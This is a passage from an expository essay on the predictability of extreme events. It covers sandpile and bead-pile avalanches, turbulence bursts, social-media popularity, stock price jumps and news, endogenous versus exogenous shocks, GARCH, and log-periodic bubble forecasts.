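Each term is a count. A perfect forecaster scores 1, and random guessing scores about 0. False alarms lower the coefficient heavily when events are rare. In the earlier example of a one-in-a-thousand event, a forecaster with a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5% has a Peirce skill score of 0.85 but a Matthews coefficient of 0.12.

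The longer histories did not help. Velichko and Pham chose the history length using validation data, where the score, averaged over forecast gaps from 0 to 15, was 0.316 with 15 time units of history and 0.311 with 90. The lengths in between scored from 0.309 to 0.312. The forecast gap mattered far more. On separate test data, the classifier with the shortest history scored 0.641 with no gap, 0.369 with a gap of 5, 0.187 with a gap of 10 and 0.100 with a gap of 30.

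This is roughly what we would expect from Takens' theorem. Seven successive values are typically enough to identify the state of a system with three variables, and the shortest history contained 30. Older values therefore add little, while chaos makes any small uncertainty about the present state grow with the forecast gap. This system has no environment, so the missing information could not have been there.

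The experiment also can't show that the older data contained nothing useful. Velichko and Pham used the first half of the run for training, so the classifier had only about 20 events to learn from. A model trained on so few examples can easily fail to benefit from extra data, even though extra data can't make the best possible model worse.

Velichko and Pham then added random pushes to the observed variable. Moderate pushes raised the average score at gaps of 0 to 5 from 0.456 to 0.546, mostly because they caused more events and so gave the classifier more examples. When every training set had the same number of positive examples, the gain shrank from 0.090 to 0.028 and was no longer statistically significant. A shortage of examples therefore probably caused some of the errors in the undisturbed system. The strongest pushes made forecasts with longer gaps worse. With equal numbers of examples,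 the average score at gaps of 5 to 15 fell from 0.226 to 0.174, and fell in all ten pairs of runs. This drop reflects a loss of information, because future random pushes can't be predicted from the past record.

### When each side is right

Much of the dispute is about how far ahead a forecast must be made. Suppose rain falls in the hills at noon, the river in a town starts to rise at 3 p.m., and the flood begins at 9 p.m. Rain gauges in the hills can give up to nine hours' warning, and the river's own record can give up to six. The record may be enough for a five-hour forecast, but it can't be enough for an eight-hour forecast unless the river's past also helps to predict the rain. Both sides can therefore be right about the same flood if they have different lead times in mind.

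The system's record is enough to predict an event when the outside condition affects the system well before the event, and strongly enough to stand out from noise and measurement error. The condition must then last, or change predictably, until the event. A slow approach to a tipping point and a long spell of market stress that has already begun can both meet these requirements. The forecaster also needs equations or enough past data to recognize the warning.

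Outside data are necessary when the outside influence arrives suddenly, when its early effects are too faint to detect, or when the forecaster needs more warning than the system's response allows. The faint effects of θ₁ on θ₃ and of γ on u are examples of the second case. But outside data help only if someone can measure the outside condition in time and knows how it relates to the event. If the event depends on a random push that comes after the forecast, and nothing measurable beforehand determines that push, neither kind of data is enough to predict the event.

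## Whether the largest events give more warning than smaller ones

In tests on random numbers, piles of sand and beads, turbulent fluids and online videos, most researchers found that larger events are easier to predict, but the answer depends on what counts as an event and how the forecasts are scored. Bak argued that large avalanches begin exactly as small ones do, in which case a forecaster can't pick them out in advance. If the system is instead different before a large event, the difference may grow with the event's size, and the largest events could be the easiest to forecast.

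### Jumps and threshold crossings

Hallerberg and Kantz studied jumps, in which a quantity rises by at least a given amount from one measurement to the next. Their series consisted of independent random numbers, so the only possible warning was the latest value, with a jump more likely after a low value.

When values followed a bell curve, larger jumps were easier to predict. If a forecaster raises an alarm after every value in the lowest tenth, the alarms precede 19% of all rises, 52% of rises of at least two standard deviations, and 90% of rises of at least four. A very large rise usually comes from a moderately low value followed by a moderately high one.

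Under a power law, larger jumps were harder to predict, and the hit rate of the same alarm fell towards 10%, which is no better than guessing. A very large jump comes from a single enormous value, as in the rule of one big jump, and the value before it is ordinary.

Hallerberg and Kantz report that size made no significant difference for an exponential distribution, whose tail lies between the two. In 12.5 million velocity readings from a turbulent air jet, they likewise found that larger jumps were easier to predict where the data followed a bell curve, but not where the tails were exponential. The exponential result is hard to reconcile with their formulas, which imply that the alarm would catch 56% of jumps of at least two standard deviations and 72% of jumps of at least four.

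Hallerberg, Altmann and colleagues (2006), in *Precursors of extreme increments*, found that larger jumps in bell-curve series were easier to predict even when successive values were correlated.

The results were different when the event was a value above a fixed threshold. Hallerberg and Kantz (2008), in *How does the quality of a prediction depend on the magnitude*, used series in which each value is 0.75 times the previous one plus a random part. Values above higher thresholds were easier to predict under all three distributions, and the best warning was a high value instead of a low one. In the bell-curve case, raising an alarm after any value in the highest tenth caught 42% of values above one standard deviation, 76% of those above two and 96% of those above three. Many of these were easy to predict because the quantity was already above the threshold, but higher thresholds still made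 events easier to predict when Hallerberg and Kantz counted only crossings from below.

Hallerberg and Kantz made the exponential and power-law series from the bell-curve one by replacing each value with a value of the same rank from the new distribution. The highest thousandth of values therefore occurs at the same moments in all three series, with equivalent warnings beforehand, so the three distributions are not separate tests. This shows that relabeling the values of a series doesn't change how predictable its threshold crossings are, but it doesn't show that heavy-tailed processes in general give a warning.

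A series whose random part has a heavy tail can behave quite differently. Suppose that part follows a power law with an exponent of 3. At very high thresholds, about 58% of the values above the threshold come from a new shock in the same step, which can't be predicted from the record. The other 42% are left over from an earlier shock, and in those cases the previous value was already above the threshold. Nearly every crossing from below therefore comes without warning, however large it is. Verma, Stoev and Chen (2024), in *On the optimal prediction of extreme events in heavy-tailed time series*, derive the best possible alarms for such series and apply their methods to solar flares.

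### How the score affects the answer

Hallerberg and Kantz judged forecasts by the ROC curve, which doesn't depend on how rare the events are. In the bell-curve example, an alarm raised after the highest tenth of values is correct 66% of the time for an event threshold of one standard deviation, 17% for two and 1.3% for three. The largest events are the most predictable by hit rate, even though the smallest share of their alarms is correct.

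The result is different again for forecasts of an event's exact size, which can become less accurate as events get larger. Sterk and Holland (2018), in *Extreme value laws and mean squared error growth in dynamical systems*, ran the same model twice from slightly different starting points and treated one run as the forecast and the other as the outcome. They measured the squared difference between the two whenever the outcome passed a threshold. Assuming a linear relationship between forecast and outcome, they showed that once the threshold is high enough, raising it further always increases the average error.

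Forecasts usually fall further short of larger events because they tend to be closer to the average than the outcomes are. If the correlation between forecasts and outcomes is 0.75, outcomes 2 standard deviations above average have an average forecast of 1.5, and outcomes 4 standard deviations above average have an average forecast of 3. The typical shortfall therefore doubles from 0.5 to 1. The error can decrease as the threshold for an extreme event rises only if the quantity has an upper limit, and even then only at lower thresholds.

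In *Predictability of threshold exceedances in dynamical systems*, the meteorologist Tamás Bódai tested yes-or-no forecasts on a simple model of the atmosphere. Events above higher thresholds were again easier to predict, provided that the bins used to sort the past data had a suitable width. If the bins are too narrow, many contain only one past case, and the estimated probabilities are unreliable. Bódai considers the result typical of such systems but not universal.

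Many weather forecasters nevertheless say that extremes are harder to predict. Bódai argues that forecasts based on enough precise past data are about as skilful as forecasts from a perfect model's equations, so both should do better at higher thresholds. Real models contain errors, which Bódai suggests may be why their forecasts get worse for extremes. If so, extremes are harder to predict because of errors in the models, not because the atmosphere gives too little warning.

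### Warnings in simulated piles

Avalanches test Bak's claim more directly, because the claim is based on the sandpile model. In *Prediction of Large Events in Directed Sandpiles*, Shah (2025) used a version of the model in which grains move only downwards. A site with two grains topples and passes one to each of the two sites diagonally below. Grains leave at the bottom. The model is simple enough that Shah could calculate much of its predictability exactly. Shah compared two warnings, both based on the pile itself.

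One forecasting method uses only the dates of past avalanches. A large avalanche removes many grains along its path, so another large one in the same place is unlikely for a while. The forecaster switches the alarm off for a fixed time after each large avalanche, then keeps it on until the next. In a narrow strip of the pile, this works better than chance whatever the size of the pile. For the pile as a whole, it improves the hit rate by only about one percentage point, because avalanches elsewhere hide the quiet period. The largest avalanches are harder to predict this way because the waits between them are long and very uneven, so the alarm has to stay on for more of the time to catch them.

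The other warning is the number of grains in the pile, and it predicts larger avalanches better than smaller ones. An alarm that is on whenever the pile is fuller than average is on half the time. By Shah's formula, in a pile 100 rows high and 40 sites wide, the alarm is on before 56% of avalanches that get at least a quarter of the way down and 61% of those that reach the bottom. In a pile 10,000 rows high and 400 sites wide, it is on before only 54% of those that reach the bottom, and in an infinitely large pile it is no better than chance. The number of grains in a large pile varies too little to affect a single avalanche much.

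Bak's claim therefore holds for this second warning in the limit of a very large pile, but real systems are finite. Whether it holds also depends on the rules for how grains topple. According to Shah, earlier studies found that sufficiently large avalanches remained predictable in very large Manna piles, where toppling grains move in random directions, but apparently not in Bak's original model. Sapozhnikov, Shapoval and Shnirman (2024), in *Comparing prediction efficiency in the BTW and Manna sandpiles*, explain that the largest avalanches can be predicted because a period of low activity tends to come before them.

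If predictability changes with size in a regular way, a forecaster can use moderate events to estimate how predictable the largest ones are. Deluca, Moloney and Corral (2014), in *Data-Driven Prediction of Thresholded Time Series of Rainfall and SOC models*, did this in a sandpile model. As they raised the threshold, the distribution of quiet times between events kept the same form and predictability increased, so they could extrapolate to the most extreme events. In detailed rainfall records, the distribution didn't keep its form at high thresholds, so a forecaster can't simply extend the results for ordinary rain to the heaviest downpours.

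Another experiment tested whether large avalanches depend more on the state of the pile or on the random driving from outside. Some physicists use sandpiles to model solar flares, with avalanches representing releases of magnetic energy. *Forecasting Solar Flares by Data Assimilation in Sandpile Models* (2022) reran simulations 1,000 times from one state just before a large avalanche, with different random driving each time. A large avalanche nearly always followed in two of the three models, but the sizes varied much more in the third.

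In those two models, the stress already in the pile mattered more than the driving that came later, so a forecaster who knew the state would gain little from also knowing the driving. However, the example started from a state chosen because a large avalanche had followed it, so it can't show how often a similar-looking state isn't followed by one.

### A pile of steel beads

Ramos, Altshuler and Måløy (2008), in *Avalanche prediction in Self-organized systems*, looked for such a warning in a real pile of beads. They dropped 4-millimeter steel beads one at a time between two glass plates 4.5 millimeters apart. This kept the pile one bead thick, so a camera could record the position of every bead after each drop. The experiment lasted more than 310 hours, with more than 55,000 beads dropped onto a pile of about 3,300.

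The size of an avalanche was the number of beads that moved, including those inside the pile. The sizes followed a power law with an exponent of −1.6. Avalanches of more than 100 beads came about once every 26 drops, and those of more than 316 about once every 132. The waits between them looked random. Avalanches were slightly larger than usual just before a large one, but the increase was far too small to use for forecasts. Someone with only a list of past avalanche sizes would probably have concluded that Bak was right.

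The photographs contained more information. Ramos and colleagues divided the pile into cells, one around each bead, and calculated

ζ = C² / (4πS)

where C is a cell's perimeter and S its area. In the most orderly packing, the cells are regular hexagons and ζ is 1.103. For a square cell it is 1.273, and higher values mean more disorder. On average, disorder increased over the 50 or so drops before a large avalanche, mostly in the parts of the pile where large avalanches occurred.

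They then simulated an alarm that was on whenever the average disorder was higher than it had been 50 drops earlier. It was on 51% of the time and caught 62% of the large avalanches, with an uncertainty of 4 percentage points. They also tried making this alarm's settings stricter and adding a second alarm that was on for the 12 drops after each large avalanche. Together, the two alarms caught 65% of the large avalanches, with at least one alarm on half the time.

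The disorder alarm gives a real but weak warning. The chance of a large avalanche at the next drop was about 4.7% when the alarm was on and 3.0% when it was off. By the entropy formula, knowing whether the alarm is on removes only about 0.6% of the uncertainty about the event. Ramos and colleagues conclude that large avalanches need certain conditions inside the pile and that not every small avalanche can grow into one. Their alarm doesn't prove this, since 38% of large avalanches happened while it was off. With a better measure of the pile's structure, the alarm might have been on for some of those.

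The experiment also does not show that the very largest avalanches give more warning. The alarm caught 64% of avalanches of more than 316 beads, with an uncertainty of 7 percentage points, so this result is not clearly different from the one for large avalanches in general.

Each bead fell from the same height onto the center of the pile, so the environment hardly changed. The warning came from the system's own data, provided that data includes the positions of the beads. Ramos and colleagues think earthquakes are easier to forecast than their pile in one respect, because the waits between quakes are not purely random and allow some long-term forecasts. But seismologists can't photograph the inside of a fault, so they don't have the kind of data that gave the warning in the laboratory.

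### Bursts in a turbulent fluid

The Kolmogorov flow, the simulated fluid that Yuan and Lozano-Durán used, lets researchers compare individual events. Its driving force is steady, so its environment never changes. In *Hierarchy of Extreme-Event Predictability in Turbulence Revealed by Machine Learning*, Yang, Dong and Mengaldo (2026) trained a neural network on the fluid's past velocities to generate many possible futures from a given state. They defined extreme events as bursts in which the overall intensity of swirling motion was in its top 1%.

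For each of 211 bursts, the prediction horizon was how far ahead the network could predict the peak better than a forecast based only on the long-run distribution. The horizon was measured in Lyapunov times, where one Lyapunov time is roughly how long a tiny error takes to grow by a factor of 2.7. Most bursts became unpredictable beyond one or two Lyapunov times, but a few were still predictable more than four ahead, so the average horizon would be a poor guide to an individual burst.

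Yang and colleagues removed small structures from the starting data and repeated the forecasts to find out which features made the bursts predictable. The forecast horizons changed little until the removed structures were about 30% as wide as the simulated area, so the useful information was in the large-scale flow. Groups of about four vortices became more common as a burst approached, and they lasted longer before the most predictable bursts than before the least predictable ones.

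Other studies of the same flow also point to large-scale patterns. Vela-Martin and Avila (2022), in *Large-scale circulation patterns rule the predictability of extreme events*, used millions of simulations with slightly altered starting points and found that predictable and unpredictable bursts develop from two different patterns. According to *A variational approach to probing extreme events in turbulent dynamical systems* (2017), energy passes from one large-scale wave to the average flow as a burst begins, and tracking that wave gives a short-term forecast. *Dynamics-Informed Deep Learning for Predicting Extreme Events* (2026) links the start of a burst to growing disturbances that briefly line up with the driving force.

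Yang and colleagues found that the strongest bursts tended to be the least predictable, while those that could be predicted furthest ahead were usually moderate. Hallerberg and Kantz found the opposite for threshold crossings. The scoring method may explain part of the difference. Yang and colleagues compared the error in the predicted peak with a fixed reference, calculated for an event exactly at the threshold. A 10% error is larger in absolute terms for a strong burst than for a moderate one, so forecasts of strong bursts reach the cutoff sooner. A yes-or-no forecast of the same bursts might give a different ranking.

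Bursts of similar size can give very different amounts of warning, depending on how they form. A forecaster who knows only the size of past bursts can't tell which kind is coming, but one who can see the large-scale flow may be able to.

### Videos, discussions and scientific papers

Online attention has a very heavy tail, with most videos getting few views and a handful getting millions. In *Predictability of Extreme Events in Social Media*, Miotto and Altmann (2014) asked how well a forecaster could identify the most successful items in advance. They used data on 16.2 million YouTube videos, 4.6 million questions on the programming site Stack Overflow, 800,000 threads in Usenet discussion groups and 72,246 papers in the journal *PLOS ONE*.

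The researchers first sorted the items by a fact known at publication, such as a video's category or a paper's number of authors. For each group, they calculated the share of items that later passed a threshold of attention. A forecaster who knows only this fact gets the highest hit rate at any given false-alarm rate by raising alarms first for the group with the highest share, then for the next highest, and so on.

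Their measure of predictability, Π, is twice the area between the resulting ROC curve and the diagonal. It can also be written as

Π = Σ P(g) P(h) [P(E | g) − P(E | h)] / (P(E) [1 − P(E)])

The sum runs over every pair of groups, where g is the group with the higher share of successes. P(g) and P(h) are the shares of all items in each group, and E is the event that an item passes the threshold. Π is zero if the groups do equally well and one if the fact separates every success from every failure. In one test with YouTube categories, Π was 0.32, which means a randomly chosen success would rank above a randomly chosen failure about 66% of the time, counting ties as half. A video's category was much more informative than the day of the week it appeared.

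In all four datasets, predictability increased with the threshold. Miotto and Altmann attribute this to differences between the groups' tails. Suppose half of all videos belong to a category with a tail exponent of 1 and half to one with an exponent of 1.5, and 10% of each reach 1,000 views. At that threshold, knowing a video's category doesn't help predict whether it will reach it, so Π is zero. At 10,000 views, 1% of the first category and 0.32% of the second reach the threshold, and Π is 0.26. At 100,000 views, the shares are 0.1% and 0.01%, and Π is 0.41. As the threshold rises, more of the videos that reach it come from the first category, so knowing the category helps more.

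A forecaster still can't say which video will succeed, because even in the better category, 999 of every 1,000 videos fail to reach 100,000 views. Miotto and Altmann also show that videos with the same number of views soon after publication can have very different futures. Their result is about ranking items by their chances of success, which can all be tiny.

If the system is an item's count of views or votes, facts such as the item's category are part of its environment. These facts became more useful for predicting success at higher thresholds, as the case for the environment predicts, but so did early attention, which is part of the system's own record. Early attention usually soon became the more useful predictor. Miotto and Altmann didn't measure how much the facts known at publication add to a forecast that already uses the early counts, which is what I(E; Z | X) would require. Before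 publication there are no counts, so a forecaster has only the outside facts.

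## Financial crashes and crises

Financial markets are a good place to test the rival claims, because exchanges record every trade and news agencies record when each story appeared. Identifying the cause of a large price move doesn't settle which data could forecast it, since a cause outside the market may give no warning. According to the efficient-market theory, prices already reflect all available information, so only unexpected news can move them far, and such moves can't be forecast. However, a crash that builds up inside the market may leave signs in past prices.

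### Large price moves and the news

If news moves prices, large moves should coincide with important news. Cutler, Poterba and Summers tested this on the US market in *What Moves Stock Prices?* (1988). They had difficulty explaining more than a third of the variance of returns with economic news, such as unexpected changes in industrial production or interest rates. They also examined 49 major events between 1941 and 1987 that the *New York Times* had described as important to investors. On those days the market moved by an average of 1.46%, up or down, compared with 0.56% on all days.

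Cutler and colleagues then looked up the newspaper's explanations for the 50 largest daily moves since 1946. Some were convincing, such as President Eisenhower's heart attack as the explanation for a 6.62% fall in 1955. But when the market fell 6.73% on September 3, 1946, the newspaper found "no basic reason for the assault on prices". On most of the 50 days, they did not consider the reported news particularly important.

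Joulin, Lefevre and colleagues (2008), in *Stock price jumps*, compared price jumps with company news minute by minute. They counted a jump whenever a stock's one-minute price move was more than four times its average over two hours. For about 160 US stocks over 149 trading days, they found 177,674 jumps but only 6,443 news items about the companies. Even if every news item had caused a jump, news would explain less than 4% of the jumps. A jump was only about twice as likely as usual in the two minutes after a news item, so most news caused no jump.

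Company news leaves out events that affect the whole economy, so Joulin and colleagues treated any minute in which about 10% of the stocks jumped together as a sign of important economic news. These minutes accounted for 13% of the jumps in individual stocks, or 21% when jumps across whole sectors were included. Unusually large trades did not explain the rest. Joulin and colleagues suspect brief shortages of liquidity, meaning that too few people are offering to buy or sell. The orders waiting on an exchange are worth between 0.001% and 0.01% of a company's market value, so if traders withdraw some of them, an ordinary order can move the price a long way.

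Other researchers find a much larger role for news. In *What Triggers Stock Market Jumps?*, Baker, Bloom and colleagues (2021) read next-day newspaper reports about the 1,179 days from 1900 to 2023 on which the US market moved by at least 2.5%. The newspapers gave no reason for 17% of these moves, and that share fell from about 35% to 10% over 90 years. In *News as sources of jumps in stock returns*, Jeon, McCurdy and Zhao (2022) used 21 million articles about more than 9,000 companies and found that jumps in single stocks were significantly related to news, increasingly so in recent decades. In *Jumps, News, and Subsequent Return Dynamics*, Xiao, Yin and Zhao (2020) found an intermediate role for news, linking 43% of the jumps in funds that track US stock indexes to economic news.

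The disagreement is partly about what counts as an explanation. Journalists have to write something about a large fall, and Cutler and colleagues found much of what they wrote unconvincing. Baker and colleagues, however, checked their own classifications against the dates of central bank announcements, statistical releases and elections, and found that they matched reasonably well.

The studies also measure different things. A one-minute jump in one stock may come from a single careless order, while a 2.5% move in the whole market involves thousands of companies. Joulin and colleagues looked only at trading hours, but companies tend to publish their biggest surprises, such as earnings, when the exchange is closed. *Interpretable Systematic Risk around the Clock* (He, 2026) covers nearly 24 hours a day, uses a language model to match market-wide jumps to newswire stories, and estimates what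 investors earn for bearing each kind of jump risk. With data from trading hours alone, the estimates were much noisier and sometimes had the wrong sign.

Larger moves are also more often explained by news. Baker and colleagues found that newspapers offered no explanation for 43% of moves on a small random sample of ordinary days. Between 1945 and 2019, the unexplained share was 17% for moves of 2 to 2.5% and 10% for larger ones. The one-minute data follow the same pattern. The number of jumps larger than s times the average move falls as s^(−4) for jumps without news, but only as s^(−2.7) for jumps with news. *The endogenous dynamics of markets* (2010) extends these curves and estimates that jumps with news would become more common than jumps without news at an s of about 60. By the same curves, there are about 3 jumps with news for every 100 without at an s of 4, and 24 for every 100 at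 an s of 20.

This supports the view that extreme events can be predicted only from a system's environment, because outside causes should then matter more for the largest events. The support is limited because jumps of 60 times the average are far beyond the observed range, and journalists may try harder to explain large moves.

### Outside shocks and internal bursts

Since a news feed may miss the cause of a jump, some researchers look instead at how the market behaves before and after it. Sornette and Helmstetter, in *Endogeneous Versus Exogeneous Shocks in Systems with Memory*, provide the theory. They describe a system's activity, such as the volatility of a market, as the sum of its responses to all past pushes:

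A(t) = ∫ η(τ) K(t − τ) dτ

The integral runs over all times τ before t. Here η(τ) is the push at time τ, and K is how much of its effect remains after a given delay. If one large outside shock raises activity by an amount proportional to A₀ at time zero, the average excess activity afterwards is

A₀ K(t)

and there is no build-up beforehand. But a burst can also come from many small pushes whose effects happen to add up. In that case, the average excess activity at a time t before or after the peak is proportional to

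A₀ ∫ K(|t| + u) K(u) du

where u runs from zero to infinity. The build-up is therefore a mirror image of the decline.

If K falls as 1/t^(1−θ), with θ between 0 and 0.5, activity fades in the same way after an outside shock but more slowly, as 1/t^(1−2θ), after an internal burst. For example, if θ is 0.3, the excess activity ten hours after an outside shock is 20% of its one-hour level. After an internal burst, it is 40%, because many of the earlier pushes still have an effect.

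In *Endogenous versus Exogenous Origins of Crises*, Sornette describes a useful check of the theory, a study of about 140 books that reached the top 50 on Amazon. One book rose from a rank in the 2,000s to sixth place in less than 12 hours after an article in the *New York Times*. Another rose and fell almost symmetrically over about four months, with no such article. Sales declined after their peaks with an exponent close to either 0.7 or 0.4, as the theory predicts for a θ of 0.3. The great majority of peaks with the faster decline (0.7) had begun with an abrupt jump, so the two signs of an outside shock usually occurred together.

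Marcaccioli, Bouchaud and Benzaquen looked for the same signs in 300 New York stocks from 2015 to 2019 (*Exogenous and Endogenous Price Jumps Belong to Different Dynamical Classes*, 2021). Like Joulin and colleagues, they found that volatility faded faster after price jumps accompanied by news than after those without.

| | Exponent after an outside shock | Exponent after an internal burst |
|---|---|---|
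| Theory with θ = 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| US stocks, 2004–2006 (Joulin and colleagues) | about 1 | about 0.5 |
| US stocks, 2015–2019 (Marcaccioli and colleagues) | 0.68 | 0.40 |

The agreement in the last row is impressive, but the exponents depend on the model. Sornette also describes a volatility model in which the exponent is 0.5 after an outside shock, but after an internal one it depends on the size of the burst. Under that model, an exponent of 0.5 would indicate outside news, whereas Joulin and colleagues found it after jumps without news.

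The word "endogenous" can also mislead, because the small pushes that add up to an internal burst may themselves be news from outside. Sornette accepts that one could argue there are no truly endogenous peaks. The test therefore distinguishes one large push from many small ones, but it doesn't show whether the pushes came from outside. Many crises have both outside and internal causes. The attacks of September 11, 2001 were an outside shock to US airlines, but Sornette and Helmstetter point out that the industry was already in trouble. Passenger traffic had grown by only 0.7% in the first eight months of that year, after nearly 4% a year in the previous decade.

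Forecasting, however, depends on the number of pushes, since only an accumulation gives a warning. If K in the formula for A(t) falls as 1/(t + c)^0.7, where c is a short delay, and the pushes are independent, someone who knows all the past pushes can predict a share (c/(c + h))^0.4 of the variance of activity at lead time h. This share is 76% at a lead time of c, 38% at 10c and 16% at 100c. Even an entirely "endogenous" burst is therefore mostly unpredictable except shortly beforehand.

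### Sorting jumps by their shape

Marcaccioli and colleagues grouped price jumps that came close together into 106,680 clusters, of which only 1,073 (1%) began near a news item. Average volatility began to rise up to 75 minutes before the clusters without news, but hardly rose before those with news. The 1% share understates the role of outside events, because the researchers removed clusters shared by more than 10% of the stocks to exclude the effects of economic news.

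They then tried to tell the two kinds apart by the shape of volatility around each cluster. On data not used to develop the method, it scored a randomly chosen news cluster higher than a randomly chosen cluster without news 72% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This is a modest success, but it is not a forecast, because the method uses volatility after the jump as well as before it. It also starts from jumps that happened, so it doesn't count the times when volatility built up and then died away without a jump.

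In *Riding Wavelets*, Aubrun, Morel and colleagues (2024) sorted 37,452 price jumps by shape, without using news to train the method. They measured shape with wavelets, short wave-like patterns that pick out changes on different time scales. About half of the jumps had the shape of an outside shock, with more activity afterwards than before, but only 4.3% occurred within three minutes of a news item.

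Some of this gap comes from incomplete news data. The largest joint jump in their records came on September 24, 2019, when Nancy Pelosi announced an impeachment inquiry into President Trump and 248 stocks jumped in the same minute. Their company news feed did not link those jumps to the announcement. Trading may also increase before an announcement if news leaks or investors know when it is due, which can make an outside shock look internal.

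Aubrun and colleagues also found an unexpected group of "anticipatory" jumps, with most of the activity before the jump and little after it. These may be internal bursts that traders quickly dismissed or reactions to scheduled announcements that turned out to be unimportant, and the shape of the activity over time doesn't show which.

Aubrun and colleagues explain the rest of the gap by contagion. One stock jumps after an internal build-up, traders in other stocks treat the jump as news, and those stocks jump without a build-up of their own. In the flash crash of May 6, 2010, for example, an automated selling program drove down a stock index future in less than 30 minutes and US stocks followed. Their evidence includes the number of stocks in each joint jump, which follows a power law close to what a contagion model predicts. This is weak evidence, because a shared outside stress produces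 a power law without contagion in Newman and Sneppen's model. It is better evidence that stocks in many joint jumps behaved quite differently just before and after the jump. The journal version, *Identifying new classes of financial price jumps with wavelets* (2025), is slightly more cautious and presents contagion as something the analysis "suggests".

The internal share of a market's activity is also hard to measure. Sornette and Utkin (2009), in *Limits of Declustering Methods for Disentangling Exogenous from Endogenous Events*, tested the standard methods on simulated records in which they knew which events had triggered which. With a few thousand events and a long memory, the methods made large errors in estimating both the rate of outside events and the share of events triggered by earlier ones. The errors were smaller when the memory was shorter.

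A slowly changing environment can cause similar confusion. If outside news arrives more often in some months than in others, jumps will cluster even if none triggers another. Marcaccioli and colleagues note that Wehrli and others make a similar criticism of the claim that markets are close to a critical state. Marcaccioli's group accepts that the criticism may be right and uses the theory only as a convenient description.

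### Whether leverage is inside the market

Some economists reply that jumps without public news may come from private news. *Mandelbrot, Financial Markets and the Origins of "Econophysics"* (2026) argues that, in that case, the market's internal state matters more than the news, because it determines whether a small disturbance grows into a large move. That state includes liquidity, herding and leverage (borrowing to buy assets). When prices fall, losses may force leveraged investors to sell, which pushes prices down further.

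Leverage is part of the system's own data only if the system is defined as the whole market. If the system is defined as the price alone, its record contains only past prices, and leverage is part of the environment.

| Data | System is the price | System is the market | System is the economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past prices | Own record | Own record | Own record |
| Waiting orders, investors' leverage | Environment | Own record | Own record |
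| Total bank credit, company earnings | Environment | Environment | Own record |
| Earthquakes, foreign wars | Environment | Environment | Environment |

The same crash could therefore support either answer, depending on whether the system is taken to be the price or the whole market. If heavy borrowing makes a crash likely and past prices don't reveal it, predicting the crash requires data from outside the price series, but that data is still part of the market's own record. Contagion is ambiguous in the same way, because a jump that spreads from one stock to another is an outside shock to the second stock but internal to the market.

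*Mastering Uncertainty* lists leverage with temperature as a control parameter, a condition that can push a system past a threshold. Sornette later describes it as one of the internal feedbacks that drive bubbles. Both descriptions are reasonable, since rising prices encourage borrowing, which raises prices further.

Data from outside the price record don't always give an earlier warning. Marcaccioli and colleagues also measured how thinly spread the waiting orders were. About 15 minutes before price jumps without news, the orders became slightly more thinly spread, an hour after the first detectable rise in volatility. They expect most of the liquidity loss to happen in under a minute, which their data could not show.

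### Forecasting volatility from past prices

Benoit Mandelbrot, the mathematician, observed that "large changes tend to be followed by large changes, of either sign". Past prices are therefore much better at forecasting the size of the next move than its direction. Standard volatility models use this. In a common one, called GARCH, the forecast variance for tomorrow is

v(next) = w + a r² + b v

where r is today's return, v is the variance that the model forecast for today, and w, a and b are constants.

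Suppose w is 0.02, a is 0.1 and b is 0.88, with returns in percent. In calm times the standard deviation is 1%, and the chance of a fall of more than 5% under a bell curve is about one in 3.5 million. If the market then moves by 5%, the forecast standard deviation for the next day rises to 1.84%, and the chance of a fall of more than 5% rises to about one in 300. The extra variance takes about 34 days to halve. The forecast changes only after the first shock, as in the earlier example of calm and stressed days.

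Volatility may also give some warning of jumps with no clear cause. Baker and colleagues found that the market was more volatile around these jumps than around jumps with a clear cause, for at least two weeks before and after. Marcaccioli and colleagues found a similar build-up before jumps without news, but over minutes instead of weeks. However, Baker and colleagues' finding is only a difference between averages, and they did not count the volatile fortnights that were not followed by a jump.

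### The log-periodic bubble model

Sornette claims that past prices can reveal a coming crash even when the market is calm. According to *Mastering Uncertainty*, the crashes of 1929, 1987, 2000 and 2008 all came after accelerating price growth, often with stable or falling volatility. A GARCH forecaster would see little danger in such a period. Sornette regards these crashes as dragon kings and expects the positive feedback behind them to leave a particular pattern in prices, the log-periodic power law. In its usual form, the logarithm of the price p follows

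ln p(t) = A + B(T − t)^m + C(T − t)^m cos(ω ln(T − t) − φ)

T is the critical time, when the bubble is most likely to end. If B is negative and m is between 0 and 1, the second term makes growth accelerate as T approaches. With an m of 0.5, this term contributes ten times as much to the growth rate one day before T as it does 100 days before. The last term adds oscillations that get faster. If ω is about 9, each oscillation is half as long as the one before, so peaks might come 200, 100, 50 and 25 days before T.

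The forecaster fits seven numbers to past prices: A, B, C, T, m, ω and φ. This lets the curve match many price patterns, but a rising price with a few irregular swings may fit it reasonably well even if no crash is coming. The result can also depend on the start date the forecaster chooses for the fit.

In *Endogenous versus Exogenous Origins of Crises*, Sornette reports a test he ran with Anders Johansen on stocks, bonds, currencies and gold. They measured drawdowns, which are unbroken runs of losses, and found that the largest 1% occurred 10 to 100 times more often than expected from the other 99%. They identified 49 exceptional drawdowns and checked whether the log-periodic pattern had come before each one. The pattern preceded 25, which they classified as endogenous. They classified 22 as exogenous and linked the remaining two to a long decline in Japan. Of the 31 exceptional drawdowns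 in major stock indexes, they classified 19 as endogenous.

Johansen and Sornette found a plausible piece of outside news for each exogenous case. This is a useful check, because they had chosen the drawdowns by size, without considering the pattern. But they also defined endogenous crashes by the pattern, so the count of 25 isn't independent evidence that those crashes came from within the market. The *New York Times* blamed the October 1987 crash, which Sornette considers endogenous, on worries about the dollar and the trade deficit.

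As a test of forecasting, the study gives a hit rate of about 51% but no false-alarm rate, because it looked for the pattern only before large falls. For example, Sornette presents eight crashes in the Hong Kong stock market between 1969 and 1999, each with the pattern in the preceding six months. Those 30 years contain about 52 other half-years, and the eight crashes don't show how often the pattern appeared in them. The model would be extremely valuable if the pattern appeared in only one of them, but if it appeared in a quarter, there would be 13 false alarms for eight hits.

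Warnings published in advance are better evidence because they can't have been fitted after the event. *Mastering Uncertainty* cites a forecast about US house prices that Sornette and Wei-Xing Zhou posted in June 2005, before the peak of 2006, and successful warnings before large falls in Chinese stocks. But successes alone can't show how skilful a forecaster is, because someone who issued 20 warnings, each with a 10% chance of being right by luck, would expect two successes.

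Sornette's research group has also run a "Financial Bubble Experiment" since 2009, publishing documents at the beginning and end of each round. This is a much better design because others can count the failed warnings. *Mastering Uncertainty* doesn't include that count, so its claim of "real-world validation" is stronger than the evidence it presents.

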